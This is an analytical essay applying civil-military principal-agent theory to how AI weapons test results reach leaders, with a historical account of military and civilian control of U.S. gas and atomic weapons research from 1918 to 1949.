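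In a simplified example with invented numbers, a program manager learns that his model has failed a test. Hiding the failure lets him deliver on time, a gain of 10, but he loses 30 if it is discovered. If the chance of discovery is 20%, his expected loss is 20% of 30, or 6, so he does better to hide the failure. If the chance is 40%, his expected loss is 12, so he does better to report it. He is indifferent when the chance is one in three.

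Economists usually assume that punishment follows discovery automatically. Feaver dropped that assumption, and doing so changes the result:

| Chance of discovery | Chance of punishment after discovery | Expected cost of hiding | Gain from hiding | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 40% | 100% | 12 | 10 | No |
| 40% | 50% | 6 | 10 | Yes |

In the last row, doubling the number of inspectors has no effect, because everyone knows that half of the managers they catch will go unpunished.

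Some evidence suggests that officers shirk less when they expect to be punished for it. As Owens summarizes Feaver's history, President Truman's firing of General Douglas MacArthur, a popular hero, during the Korean War made officers expect punishment for shirking throughout the Cold War. In the 1990s they expected it less, and they stalled and leaked to the press more. But officers and civilians also disagreed more then, so fear of punishment cannot explain the whole change.

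In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compared MacArthur with General Colin Powell, who helped defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They concluded that punishment depends on how much the issue matters to the civilian leader and on whether the military supports punishing the offender. The theory rests on only two cases, but if it is right, it suggests that a manager who buries an AI test result is unlikely to be punished. Such a result rarely matters much to a president before something goes wrong, and the manager's colleagues may think he did well to deliver on time.

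In agency theory, a colonel and a civil servant who face the same gain, the same chance of discovery and the same penalty have the same reason to hide the failure. But their penalties and chances of discovery may differ. An officer can be court-martialed or forced to retire at a lower rank, which raises the penalty, but he may also have moved to another post before anyone deploys the model in the snow, which makes him less likely to be punished. Feaver allows that a sense of honor can restrain officers too. The theory therefore makes the choice between officers and civilians depend partly on careers and penalties, which can differ between programs.

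The recent cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office belong in the table's first column, because a smaller office is less likely to find a hidden failure, whoever is hiding it.

### Superiors who prefer not to know

The simple model assumes that the principal wants to find out what the agent has done. This may not hold in a weapons program, because the manager's superior often also gains from on-time delivery. If a failure would embarrass the superior, he may choose not to look for it, and he is unlikely to punish a manager who kept it from him. Both percentages in the table then fall toward zero, even though every inspection rule remains in force.

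The manager could also cancel the snow test, which is safer for him than hiding a failure because an auditor would find nothing concealed. Payne (2023) makes the related criticism that principal-agent models largely neglect what leaders do to prevent disagreements. For example, a superior who appoints only agreeable evaluators may never have to overrule one.

Punishment can make the problem worse, because people who fear their superiors may keep quiet about more than their own misconduct. Owens, who otherwise approved of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's firm hand with the military, warned in 2003 that officers believed Rumsfeld wanted "yes-men" and would not tolerate dissent. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, raises a similar concern about President Trump's firing of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and many other senior officers in 2025. She concludes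 that civilians are "most assuredly" controlling the military, but thinks the firings taught officers that displeasing the President or those close to him would end their careers. Civilian leaders can therefore have very strong control over the military and still be poorly informed about problems in a program they favor.

Warnings can be softened as they move up the chain of command even when nobody suppresses them. Connelly (2010), in *The Unequal Professional Dialogue*, gives an example from before the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. General René Cogny's staff had written a hard-hitting analysis of the coming operation. Cogny had first proposed the operation and had come to doubt it, but he sent his superior a more careful memorandum that raised some of the problems without seriously challenging the plan. His staff sneered at it. Connelly cites the historian and retired general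 Phillip Davidson, who observed that staff officers are usually blunter than their chiefs because they will not have to bear the consequences directly.

Cogny's case is hard for agency theory to explain because he was not obviously shirking. He mentioned the problems and he obeyed. *Principled Agents* tries to fill part of this gap by extending the theory to the bargaining that happens while officers are still advising, and to the cultures of the services. It argues that each service interprets an ambiguous policy through its own culture. If so, an instruction to test an AI system "thoroughly" could mean rather different things in the Army and the Navy.

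### Experts who are wrong

Experts have their own interests, which can affect their advice. *Agency Theory* compares a civilian taking military advice to a car owner who has to ask a mechanic which repairs the car needs. The mechanic knows more than the owner and earns more if the repairs are expensive. An evaluator who wants a bigger laboratory or a few more weeks with her snow pictures has a similar reason to exaggerate the danger. Better monitoring can help, just as a second mechanic's opinion helps the car owner.

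Monitoring helps less when an expert is honest but mistaken. She is "working" in Feaver's sense, since she is sincerely doing what she was hired to do, and penalties will not correct her judgment. Heavy penalties for missing a fault might just lead her to report everything that looks odd.

Another invented example shows why this matters to the official who receives her warnings. Suppose that heeding a warning causes a delay that costs $10 million, and that ignoring a correct one costs $30 million. If a quarter of her warnings are correct, ignoring one costs $7.5 million on average, so the official does better to go ahead. If half are correct, the average cost is $15 million and he should wait. Overruling an evaluator may therefore be reasonable, but only if the official has some idea of how often she has been right before. With a new kind of AI system, there may be no such record. The calculation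 is also much less helpful when ignoring a correct warning would kill people, such as a bus full of children.

### Cohen's case for asking awkward questions

Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, thought that civilians should question experts rather than defer to them or simply give them orders. In *Supreme Command* (2002), he studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as wartime leaders and found that they constantly questioned their generals, often about details. He called this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides spoke bluntly but the civilian had the last word. According to Connelly, Cohen gave three reasons for it: war is political down to its details, senior officers often disagree with each other, and the officer in charge may be the wrong person for the particular war.

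Cohen gave two examples in an interview, PBS NewsHour's *Conversation Supreme Command*. In January 1941, when Britain expected a German invasion, Churchill received a report on a military exercise in which the invaders had done very well. He demanded to know how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the Germans, what losses they had assumed, and where the Germans had found their fuel. The answers mattered because his cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them in Britain.

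The other example was chaff, material that aircraft drop to confuse radar. British bomber commanders wanted to use it over Germany to reduce their losses. The officers defending British cities objected that the Germans would copy it. Both groups were competent, and knowing more about radar would not have settled the dispute, so it went to Churchill.

Cohen's theory is the most encouraging of these for an AI evaluator. A minister does not need to understand neural networks to ask where the test pictures were taken, and a truthful answer would quickly expose the snow problem. The leaders Cohen describes also "tolerated and indeed promoted" people who disagreed with them, according to a review of *Supreme Command* in the Claremont Review of Books.

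But Cohen picked four leaders who mostly won. Duck of Minerva's *Being Wrong* (2011), a blog post by an admirer of the book, criticizes it for including no case of a civilian overriding good military advice. The post suggests adding Rumsfeld, who pushed down the size of the force that invaded Iraq, and notes that Churchill was behind Gallipoli, the disastrous landing of 1915. Cohen's evidence shows that close questioning can accompany success, but not how often such questioning makes things worse.

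Civilian leaders also have limited attention. Churchill could send for the details of one exercise, but no Secretary of Defense can do that for several hundred uses of AI. Leaders must question the right person, too. If Cogny's superior had questioned only Cogny, Cogny might have just repeated the careful memorandum.

### The right to be wrong

Feaver agrees with Cohen that civilians have final authority, and he defends that authority even when they use it badly. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," he wrote in *Armed Servants*. Citizens choose the people who govern them, and expertise does not entitle anyone to overrule that choice. Feaver prefers "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking", so he thinks officers should advise strenuously against a foolish order and then carry it out.

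In *The Right to Be Right* (2011), Feaver examines the case he knows best, President Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq in 2007 (the "surge"). Bush's key commanders recommended against it, so he could not have ordered it if he had deferred to them. But if he had simply ignored them, he might have faced a revolt of the generals and lost political support for the plan at home. Feaver thinks Bush's mixture of the two approaches worked better than either would have alone. Feaver had served on Bush's National Security Council staff, so he was not a neutral judge.

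By this reasoning, a Secretary of Defense who knows about the snow problem is entitled to send the detector to a cold country anyway. He might have good reasons, and if he doesn't, voters can hold the President responsible. An engineer who disagreed and secretly disabled the software would be substituting her judgment for theirs.

The right to be wrong covers only the decision to accept a risk, and doesn't allow anyone to change the test report. The right comes from elections, so a civil servant who manages a program doesn't have it simply because he is a civilian. He has only the authority that elected leaders and their appointees have delegated to him. If he keeps the snow pictures from the Secretary, he is shirking just as a colonel would be, and he has taken away a decision that the Secretary had the right to make, even wrongly.

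Atkinson (2023), in the University of Memphis Law Review, argues that professionals have a duty not only to serve their principals but also to make sure that those principals do not abuse the power that expert knowledge gives them. He says Huntington overlooked this second duty. The idea is attractive when an engineer works for a dictator. It is harder to apply in an ordinary dispute about test images, because somebody has to decide what counts as abuse, and the engineer is an interested party.

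Feaver has become more worried about the strain. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), he wrote that thirty years of experience had shown how hard civilians' right to be wrong is on military professionalism. He urged scholars to work on the norms that build trust between civilians and the military.

### When the military is not the only danger

Rosa Brooks thinks the debate over civilian control is too narrow. Theorists worried about civilian control because the military had a near-monopoly on large-scale force. She argues that cyberattacks, AI-generated disinformation and engineered viruses now let private groups, and even individuals, coerce whole societies. Her main example is Elon Musk, whose Starlink satellites carry communications for the American military and many other customers. Musk declined to provide the service in Crimea, so Ukrainian forces could not use it in a planned attack. A rule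 that civilians must control soldiers would not have restrained him, because he is a civilian.

Brooks also describes how a small team of computer experts, whom Musk chose and Trump authorized, quickly took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the federal government in 2025. The team was under civilian authority throughout, but she was worried by how much power technical access gave a few people who answered to almost nobody else.

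Her argument is a good reason not to treat civilian status as a safeguard in itself, particularly when the experts work for private companies and the government has to give up some control to get their skills. The older theories still have some use because, as she acknowledges, the armed forces still have far more weapons than anyone else. Her examples also concern who can coerce other people, whereas an evaluator with a worrying test result usually can't make anyone act on it.

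### Who decides and who is heard

Huntington, Cohen and Feaver all leave the basic decisions to civilian leaders. Huntington wants civilians to stay out of military operations, while Cohen wants them to question officers even about details such as fuel. Feaver adds that civilians also choose which decisions to delegate to the military. No one in this debate gives technical experts a veto, and there is a reasonable democratic case for this, even where the experts know much more than the people they advise.

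The theories are much less definite about whom the civilian must hear before deciding. Feaver came closest to an answer in 2015, when he wrote that civilians have an obligation to hear unwelcome advice and not to misrepresent it in public. But he was thinking of senior officers who already meet the Secretary. The snow evaluator is several levels below them, and her findings reach the Secretary only if each person in between passes them on. Feaver also asked what the military should do when civilians seem to want it to trim its advice, and suspected that the answers would be pragmatic and fit no neat framework.

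## What happened when the army ran the laboratories, 1918 to 1945?

During each world war, the American government had to decide whether soldiers should run its weapons research. In 1918 it moved work on poison gas from a civilian bureau to the Army. In 1943 the general in charge of building the atomic bomb planned to make his physicists Army officers, but he dropped the plan after some of those he most needed objected. Scientists on the bomb project later found that a uranium plant was heading for a deadly accident, and the Army let them fix the problem. Others petitioned the president about using the bomb on Japan, but the petition never reached him.

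### Poison gas changes hands

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its Army had no experience of chemical warfare. The Bureau of Mines, a civilian agency in the Interior Department, knew about the poisonous gases in coal mines. So the bureau took on the research and planned to do it at American University in Washington, according to HistoryNet. Its director, Van Manning, sent recruiters around the country, and within two months 118 chemists had offered support, according to Distillations magazine.

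The bureau's staff always included military personnel. Manning (1918), in *Report to the Secretary of the Interior*, counted 743 people, excluding two production plants: 376 civilians, 56 commissioned officers and 311 enlisted men. Nearly half the staff of this civilian agency was therefore military. The Army and Navy had also been its customers from the start.

In June 1918 the government transferred the whole organization to the War Department, as a step toward creating a separate Chemical Warfare Service. Historical Marker Project's *Birthplace of the Army Chemical Corps* (1960) records that the Army had by then formed its first gas regiment on the same campus and that the first companies had left for France on Christmas Day 1917. The Army now had its own gas troops to supply, which it had lacked when the bureau took the job, so it was fairly natural to put the research and the troops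 under one department.

Some of the chemists still worked under people they knew. After the move, a major general directed the service and a colonel ran its research division, but Chemical Warfare Service's *Chemical Development Section* lists W. K. Lewis, one of the bureau's early recruits, as the section's head. By July 1918 the program had 1,900 scientists and technicians, more than any earlier government research program. Distillations reports that by the end of the war, American plants were making over 140 tons of gas a day, more than Germany, France and Britain combined.

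These figures suggest the transfer did not wreck the work, but they cannot show that it helped. The July count came only weeks after the move, so the civilian bureau had probably recruited most of those people. The figures also measure output and are little help in judging safety. HistoryNet notes that nobody seems to have questioned whether Washington was a suitable place to develop poison gas. Decades later, investigators had to examine the remains of weapons tests in a residential area beside the campus. According to Gordon, they found no immediate danger to residents. Both the bureau and the military had tested there, so the remains do not show which was more careful.

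Scientists' objections to military command are much better documented for the Second World War than for the First. At least one scientist had experience of both. Richard Tolman led a section of the Chemical Warfare Service in 1918 and later became a scientific adviser to the general running the atomic bomb project, according to Caltech's *The Manhattan Project*.

### The physicists who would not be officers

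That general was Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who took command of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in September 1942. He chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Groves wanted its scientists to serve in uniform, and Oppenheimer agreed. OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*, an Energy Department history, says he accepted Groves's reasons but feared that a military chain of command was badly suited to scientific decisions.

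Recruiting was already hard for Oppenheimer, who was asking people to leave other war work without being able to tell them what the new work was for or where it was. In January 1943 he reported that only one of the men he had approached had agreed to come, Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

On January 30 Oppenheimer met Bacher and three other physicists, including Isidor Rabi, the deputy director of the MIT radar laboratory, at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Bacher asked who would have final authority over Los Alamos. "It took some time to get it out of him," Bacher recalled, as quoted in Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. He said they "were horrified" to learn that the scientists would have to take Army commissions.

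Rabi and the others told Oppenheimer that military control would cause friction and damage morale. Their more important objection was that if military superiors instructed the laboratory on any issue, all of it would have to comply, and it would "in effect lose its scientific autonomy." A civilian physicist who thought an instruction was technically wrong could argue, stall or leave, but a commissioned one would have to obey. Bacher objected from experience, since he had worked with Army officers on radar. So had Hans Bethe, another Cornell physicist whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, and both thought a military regime would be too inflexible for this work.

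The physicists could bargain because the Army had no substitute for them. Oppenheimer warned that if Groves did not meet their conditions, the project would lose the men from MIT, and many who already planned to join would reconsider.

The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (February 25, 1943) set out a compromise that divided the laboratory's work into two periods. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was a senior science administrator on the project. During the early experiments, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis," under a contract with the University of California. Once large-scale and dangerous experiments began, no earlier than January 1, 1944, the scientific and engineering staff would be commissioned officers. Nobody hired in the civilian period would have to accept a commission, and Oppenheimer could show the letter to recruits.

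Groves and Conant cited the danger of the work and the need for security as reasons for the later change, which was meant to put scientists under orders. Rabi and Bacher worried that orders would keep scientists from using their own judgment, which matters most when the work is dangerous.

The letter also divided authority at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer, a civilian directly under General Groves, would direct the scientific work and make sure the civilian staff kept it secret. An Army commanding officer, who would also report to Groves, would be responsible for the soldiers, housing and guards. Groves had executive responsibility for the whole project under a Military Policy Committee, which was chaired by a civilian, Vannevar Bush, and included a general and an admiral.

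When Bacher agreed to come, he also submitted his resignation, effective the day the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and worked for Los Alamos as a consultant. The laboratory never became military, and according to Seidel, Groves never raised the subject again.

Only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came. That number is a poor measure of how much scientists disliked the Army, because a letter had already promised them a civilian laboratory and several had other reasons for staying away. Harvard, for instance, would not release John van Vleck, even though Conant was its president. Edward Condon, who came as Oppenheimer's deputy, soon resigned over Groves's secrecy rules, which applied to civilians too.

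Some of the laboratory's civilians still had a uniformed superior. William Parsons, a Navy captain, headed its Ordnance Division, and the first group leaders under him were physicists from universities and civilian research bureaus, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*. Groves never tried a laboratory of commissioned physicists, so nobody can know how one would have performed, but he evidently thought that having the right physicists mattered more than having them in uniform.

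### The green water at Oak Ridge

Groves held to his secrecy rules much more firmly. Under a policy called compartmentalization, each worker learned only what the job required. Los Alamos designed the bomb, while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium 235, the kind that can explode, from ordinary uranium. Most people at Oak Ridge did not know what the material was for.

Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Oak Ridge staff kept making mistakes when they measured how much uranium 235 they had, despite written instructions. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, wanted to go and see what they were doing. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted and eventually went.

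At the plant he saw workers wheeling along a large container of green liquid, which was uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

The danger was an accidental chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium 235 nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split others. With enough uranium in one place, the reaction keeps itself going. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms in Feynman's telling, and reasoned that the plant would never have that much purified material at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium 235 much more easily. Feynman said that a reaction in water took less than a tenth as much uranium, perhaps a hundredth, which on his rough figures is less than two kilograms and possibly only 200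 grams. The plant would not have exploded like the bomb, but the radiation could have killed people nearby.

Nobody suppressed a warning in this case. The workers did not know there was a danger to warn about, and the officers who had considered the risk did not know the fact that made it serious. Segrè found the problem only because he had come about the measurements.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely be kept together. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and found it worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room but missed more on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the two stacks could act as one. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes farther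 apart.

Before Feynman left, Oppenheimer had told him which technical people had to be at the meeting, and to say that Los Alamos would refuse responsibility for the plant's safety if they were missing. They did attend, but a lieutenant passed on a colonel's instruction that Feynman should give them safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules without understanding them, and repeated Oppenheimer's threat. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let him explain.

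Oppenheimer had no command over Oak Ridge. He could only decline to share the responsibility, which would have left the colonel solely responsible if people died, but that was enough. This power resembled the technical authority that the Navy now gives its warrant holders, except that no rule gave it to Oppenheimer, and a less famous laboratory director might not have had it.

The plant's engineers set up small groups to do their own calculations, and they redesigned the equipment. A few months later they showed Feynman the blueprints for a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve would cause an accident. He could not read the symbols and did not know whether a little square with a cross was a valve or a window. To find out, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was absolutely right, thinking he had spotted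 a flaw in the design.

Feynman told this story long afterward, and he liked a good story. Only his account supports the colonel's five minutes at the window, but a short biography from the Nuclear Museum and the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* both confirm that he helped Oak Ridge engineers work out how to store material without an accidental chain reaction.

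### Who held the Franck Report and the petition?

Many scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on producing fuel for the bomb, had joined the project out of fear of a German bomb, but by the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten. On June 1 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, briefed his staff the next day. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, this led to a "flurry of activity," including a report by a committee under the physicist James Franck.

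Franck's group addressed *The "Franck Report"* (1945) to Stimson. The members wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but they recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder to agree on international control of nuclear weapons, and they predicted that other countries could have nuclear bombs within ten years.

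Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton passed the report on and urged Stimson to study it, but he attached a note criticizing it for ignoring the lives that using the bomb might save.

Historians are unsure whether Stimson ever saw the full document, but George Harrison, his special assistant for the project, summarized its main arguments for him in a memo of June 26 (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, remembered feeling that the Chicago scientists were "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall." They could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got a reaction.

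Washington had also consulted the Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On June 16 they wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They too cared about international relations, and wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it (Science Panel, 1945). But they also felt an obligation to help save American lives. Stimson could therefore reject the Franck Report and still be following the advice of distinguished physicists.

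Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked with Franck on the report, then tried to reach the president. He had already given a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to show it to President Truman. In his first petition, Szilard asked Truman not to use the bomb at all in the current phase of the war. It gained 59 signatures at Chicago, and he rewrote it to attract more, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945). The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated July 17 and has 70 signatures, including his own. The signers conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight, but asked Truman to rule them out unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They also asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself.

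At Oak Ridge, 67 people signed the petition before military authorities stopped it from circulating. They called it a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller planned to collect signatures until Oppenheimer, a civilian, talked him out of it. Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business exerting that kind of political pressure.

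Groves insisted that the petition go up through official channels. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its path from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who managed production, and then to Groves. Nichols wanted it to go further and asked Groves to forward the scientists' papers to the president "with proper comments," according to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 article by the journalists Knebel and Bailey based on declassified files.

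Groves didn't send the petition to Stimson's office until August, at least two weeks after its date. An assistant filed it as secret. Truman was in Germany for most of this time, meeting Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam, and he never saw the petition. The Nuclear Museum says Stimson was still in Europe too, but his diary contradicts this. An entry reproduced by Ptak (2008) puts him at the War Department on August 1, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, talking with Harrison and Groves about an official history of the bomb project. Groves could have mentioned the petition to him then.

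Truman might well have read it and gone ahead. Burr quotes the historian Robert Norris, who thinks Truman's decision amounted to not overriding existing plans. Other objections got closer to Truman without changing those plans. Knebel and Bailey, who had seen only part of the files, believed he received a dissent from Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, and a letter from O. C. Brewster, who worked on uranium production. General George Marshall, the Army's most senior officer, had argued in May for warning the Japanese first. He had no trouble getting a hearing, but the government did not follow his advice either.

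In Feaver's terms, Truman had the right to be wrong about the bomb, but officials below him decided whether he would read the petition. The first bomb was due around August 1, so holding the petition for two weeks had much the same effect as refusing to deliver it.

### Groves's side

Groves would have denied that he had usurped any authority. In an interview, Groves (1963) said the decision to use the bomb belonged to the president and that he himself had no power over it. Stimson had given him the mission of ending the war sooner. He thought the Chicago scientists started debating the bomb because they were less busy than the others and had time for "academic discussions."

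Groves also had a good case for a single head. The project cost about two billion dollars and included factories, construction crews and an air unit as well as laboratories. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) describes him as understanding that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical parts. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (Roosevelt, 1943) addressed him as "the one who has charge of all the development and manufacturing aspects." If the bomb had been late, it would have been clear whom to blame. Groves might also reasonably have feared that the project would never finish anything if every laboratory could appeal to the president about how the government should use its product.

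The security concerns were also real. At Los Alamos, Feynman opened the cabinets that held the bomb's secrets for fun. The first ones were wooden with padlocks, and anyone could tip them backward and pull papers out through the bottom. Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs was a Soviet spy. Fuchs worked at the laboratory where scientists had won the most freedom to talk to each other, so his case was about the strongest argument Groves could have had for compartmentalization.

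Groves's treatment of Szilard is harder to defend. On July 4, 1945, while Szilard's petition was still circulating, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against him, according to Dannen's *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Officials later made lists that classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Dannen concludes that the lists were probably for retaliation. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, though others left because they objected to the work.

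### Uniforms, secrecy and haste

Groves could do all this to civilians, so keeping the Los Alamos scientists out of uniform had protected them from military orders but not from a general's displeasure. Some people in uniform also spoke out, including at least two of the Chicago signers, Larned Asprey and D. C. Stewart, who belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, the Army unit for soldiers with technical skills.

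Other soldiers from that unit provide the best evidence on the effect of secrecy alone. The Army sent some of them to Los Alamos to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. Then Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got special permission for him to explain the purpose. The soldiers began working at night and inventing better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. The Army remained in charge throughout. Feynman credited the explanation for the improvement, but some of the ninefold gain must have come from replacing a supervisor who was no longer doing his job and from running several problems at once.

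The Oak Ridge case supports the same conclusion. Officers enforced the secrecy rule that kept the plant's staff ignorant, but a colonel lifted it within five minutes of hearing a good reason. The staff would have been just as ignorant under a civilian manager with the same rule. Military command may even have helped, because the colonel could decide on the spot. Feynman, who enjoyed outwitting the Army's censors, said he came away with great respect for how quickly the officers made decisions.

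Groves later recalled a standing instruction that anyone who thought something would delay the project by even a day should telephone him directly, skipping all channels. An Oak Ridge worker could perhaps have used that line to report a hazard, since an accident would have caused a delay, but only if he knew the hazard existed. Szilard's petition, which also threatened a delay, had to go through every channel.

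Safety problems continued after the war and after Army control ended. Louis Slotin, one of the project's most experienced people in this kind of experiment, was fatally injured at Los Alamos in May 1946 when a tool slipped and set off a chain reaction, according to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*. In 1958, more than a decade after civilians took over the weapons plants, uranium solution in a drum at Oak Ridge started a chain reaction of the sort Segrè had feared. In Y-12's *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident*, the site's chief engineer for preventing such accidents says that "first and foremost" the staff learned to keep large containers away from enriched uranium solutions.

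## What changed when civilians took over the nuclear weapons laboratories?

On January 1, 1947, the Army handed its atomic laboratories, factories and bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency. The weapons laboratories have belonged to civilian agencies ever since, passing to the Energy Research and Development Administration in 1975 and to the Department of Energy in 1977. Their senior experts gained a much better route to the president than Szilard had in 1945. But civilian officials also revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and engineers at one laboratory needed sixteen years to get a missile they considered unsafe removed from bombers on alert.

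### Two bills with civilians in both

The Army's own proposal included civilians, although people often describe the fight over the 1946 law as soldiers against civilians. On July 19, 1945, three days after the first atomic test, the Interim Committee (1945) reviewed a draft by Kenneth Royall, a brigadier general, and William Marbury, a lawyer, that gave officers four of the nine seats on a commission. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall answered that the field was mostly military and that Congress would probably act sooner on a bill that reflected this. Groves suggested that some members should have military experience without representing the services.

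The May-Johnson bill, named for its House and Senate sponsors, went to Congress in October. Under the bill, a full-time administrator and a deputy would run the commission's work. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, civilians were meant to hold these posts, but the president could appoint military officers in certain circumstances. Groves had wanted the administrator to follow general rules without asking the commission to approve each decision, so an officer in that job could have had a good deal of freedom.

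The House at first held a single day of hearings on the May-Johnson bill. Groves, Bush and Conant spoke for it. *The May-Johnson Bill*, a chapter of a Manhattan Project history, records that Lawrence, Fermi and (with some misgivings) Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected because they thought it would keep research under military control in peacetime, and they disliked its heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. In a petition, they warned that the commission it would create would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its own security rules could hide its actions. Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

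| | May-Johnson bill | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| **Commission** | Nine members paid by the day, four of them officers in the July draft | Five full-time members with fixed terms and no other employment |
| **Daily management** | An administrator and a deputy, who could be officers | A general manager, with an officer in charge of the Division of Military Application |
| **Military's formal role** | A military board, in the July draft | A Military Liaison Committee whose objections could go up to the president |
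| **Heaviest penalty for revealing secrets** | Ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine (the museum gives five years) | Death, if the offender meant to injure the United States |

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* in effect kept serving officers off the Atomic Energy Commission by barring commissioners from other employment, though it did not explicitly require them to be civilians. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Robert Bacher, one of the first five commissioners, had gone to Los Alamos with a resignation ready in case the laboratory became military.

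The last row of the table is surprising because the scientists got their way on who sat on the commission but mostly lost on secrecy. Y-12 National Security Complex's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* quotes McMahon's December version, which promised that basic scientific information "may be freely disseminated". Congress dropped that section as suspicion of the Soviet Union grew. The final act created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons unless the commission decided that publishing them was safe. The FBI had to investigate people before they could see any restricted data. Someone who passed it on without meaning harm, but with reason to believe it would injure the country, could get ten years in prison. The petitioners' complaint about an agency that could hide its own mistakes therefore applied about as well to the new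 commission.

Civilian control also brought party politics into the program. In 1948 Republican leaders in the Senate refused to consider Truman's nominations of the sitting commissioners for full terms, and Congress instead passed a bill on how long the commissioners would serve. Truman signed it reluctantly, complaining that it gave the program "an aura of uncertainty and of partisan politics".

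### What the military could still demand

The first version of McMahon's bill gave the armed forces such a small role that Groves opposed it. *The McMahon Bill*, another chapter of the same history, lists his objections, which included weak security and civilian custody of the weapons. The Senate then added the Military Liaison Committee, with representatives from the War and Navy Departments.

The AEC had to consult the committee on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses, and keep it fully informed. If the committee thought the AEC was harming the services' interests, it could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. If either secretary agreed, he could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final. The military could not give the AEC orders itself. The act gave the AEC's own engineers no similar right to appeal over their superiors' heads.

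The act also gave all existing atomic weapons to the AEC, while letting the president order it to deliver them to the armed forces. This led to years of argument about custody. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that custody meant physical possession of the weapons. Permission to use them was a separate matter, which the act did not address. Truman's administration feared that the military might use the bombs too soon, so it left nearly all of them with the AEC. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the commission's official history, describes a struggle over custody in 1948 and a first break in the civilian monopoly in 1951, during the Korean War. Beginning under Eisenhower, the military took possession of nearly the whole stockpile.

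Custody also affected safety. While the AEC held the bombs, its engineers could fix a faulty part in their own storehouse. Once a bomb was loaded on an Air Force plane, they had to persuade the Air Force to give it back.

### The advice of 1949

The act had the president appoint nine civilians to a General Advisory Committee, which advised the AEC on scientific and technical matters. Oppenheimer chaired it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some scientists, officers and members of Congress called for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The committee met from October 28 to 30 and unanimously opposed the crash program.

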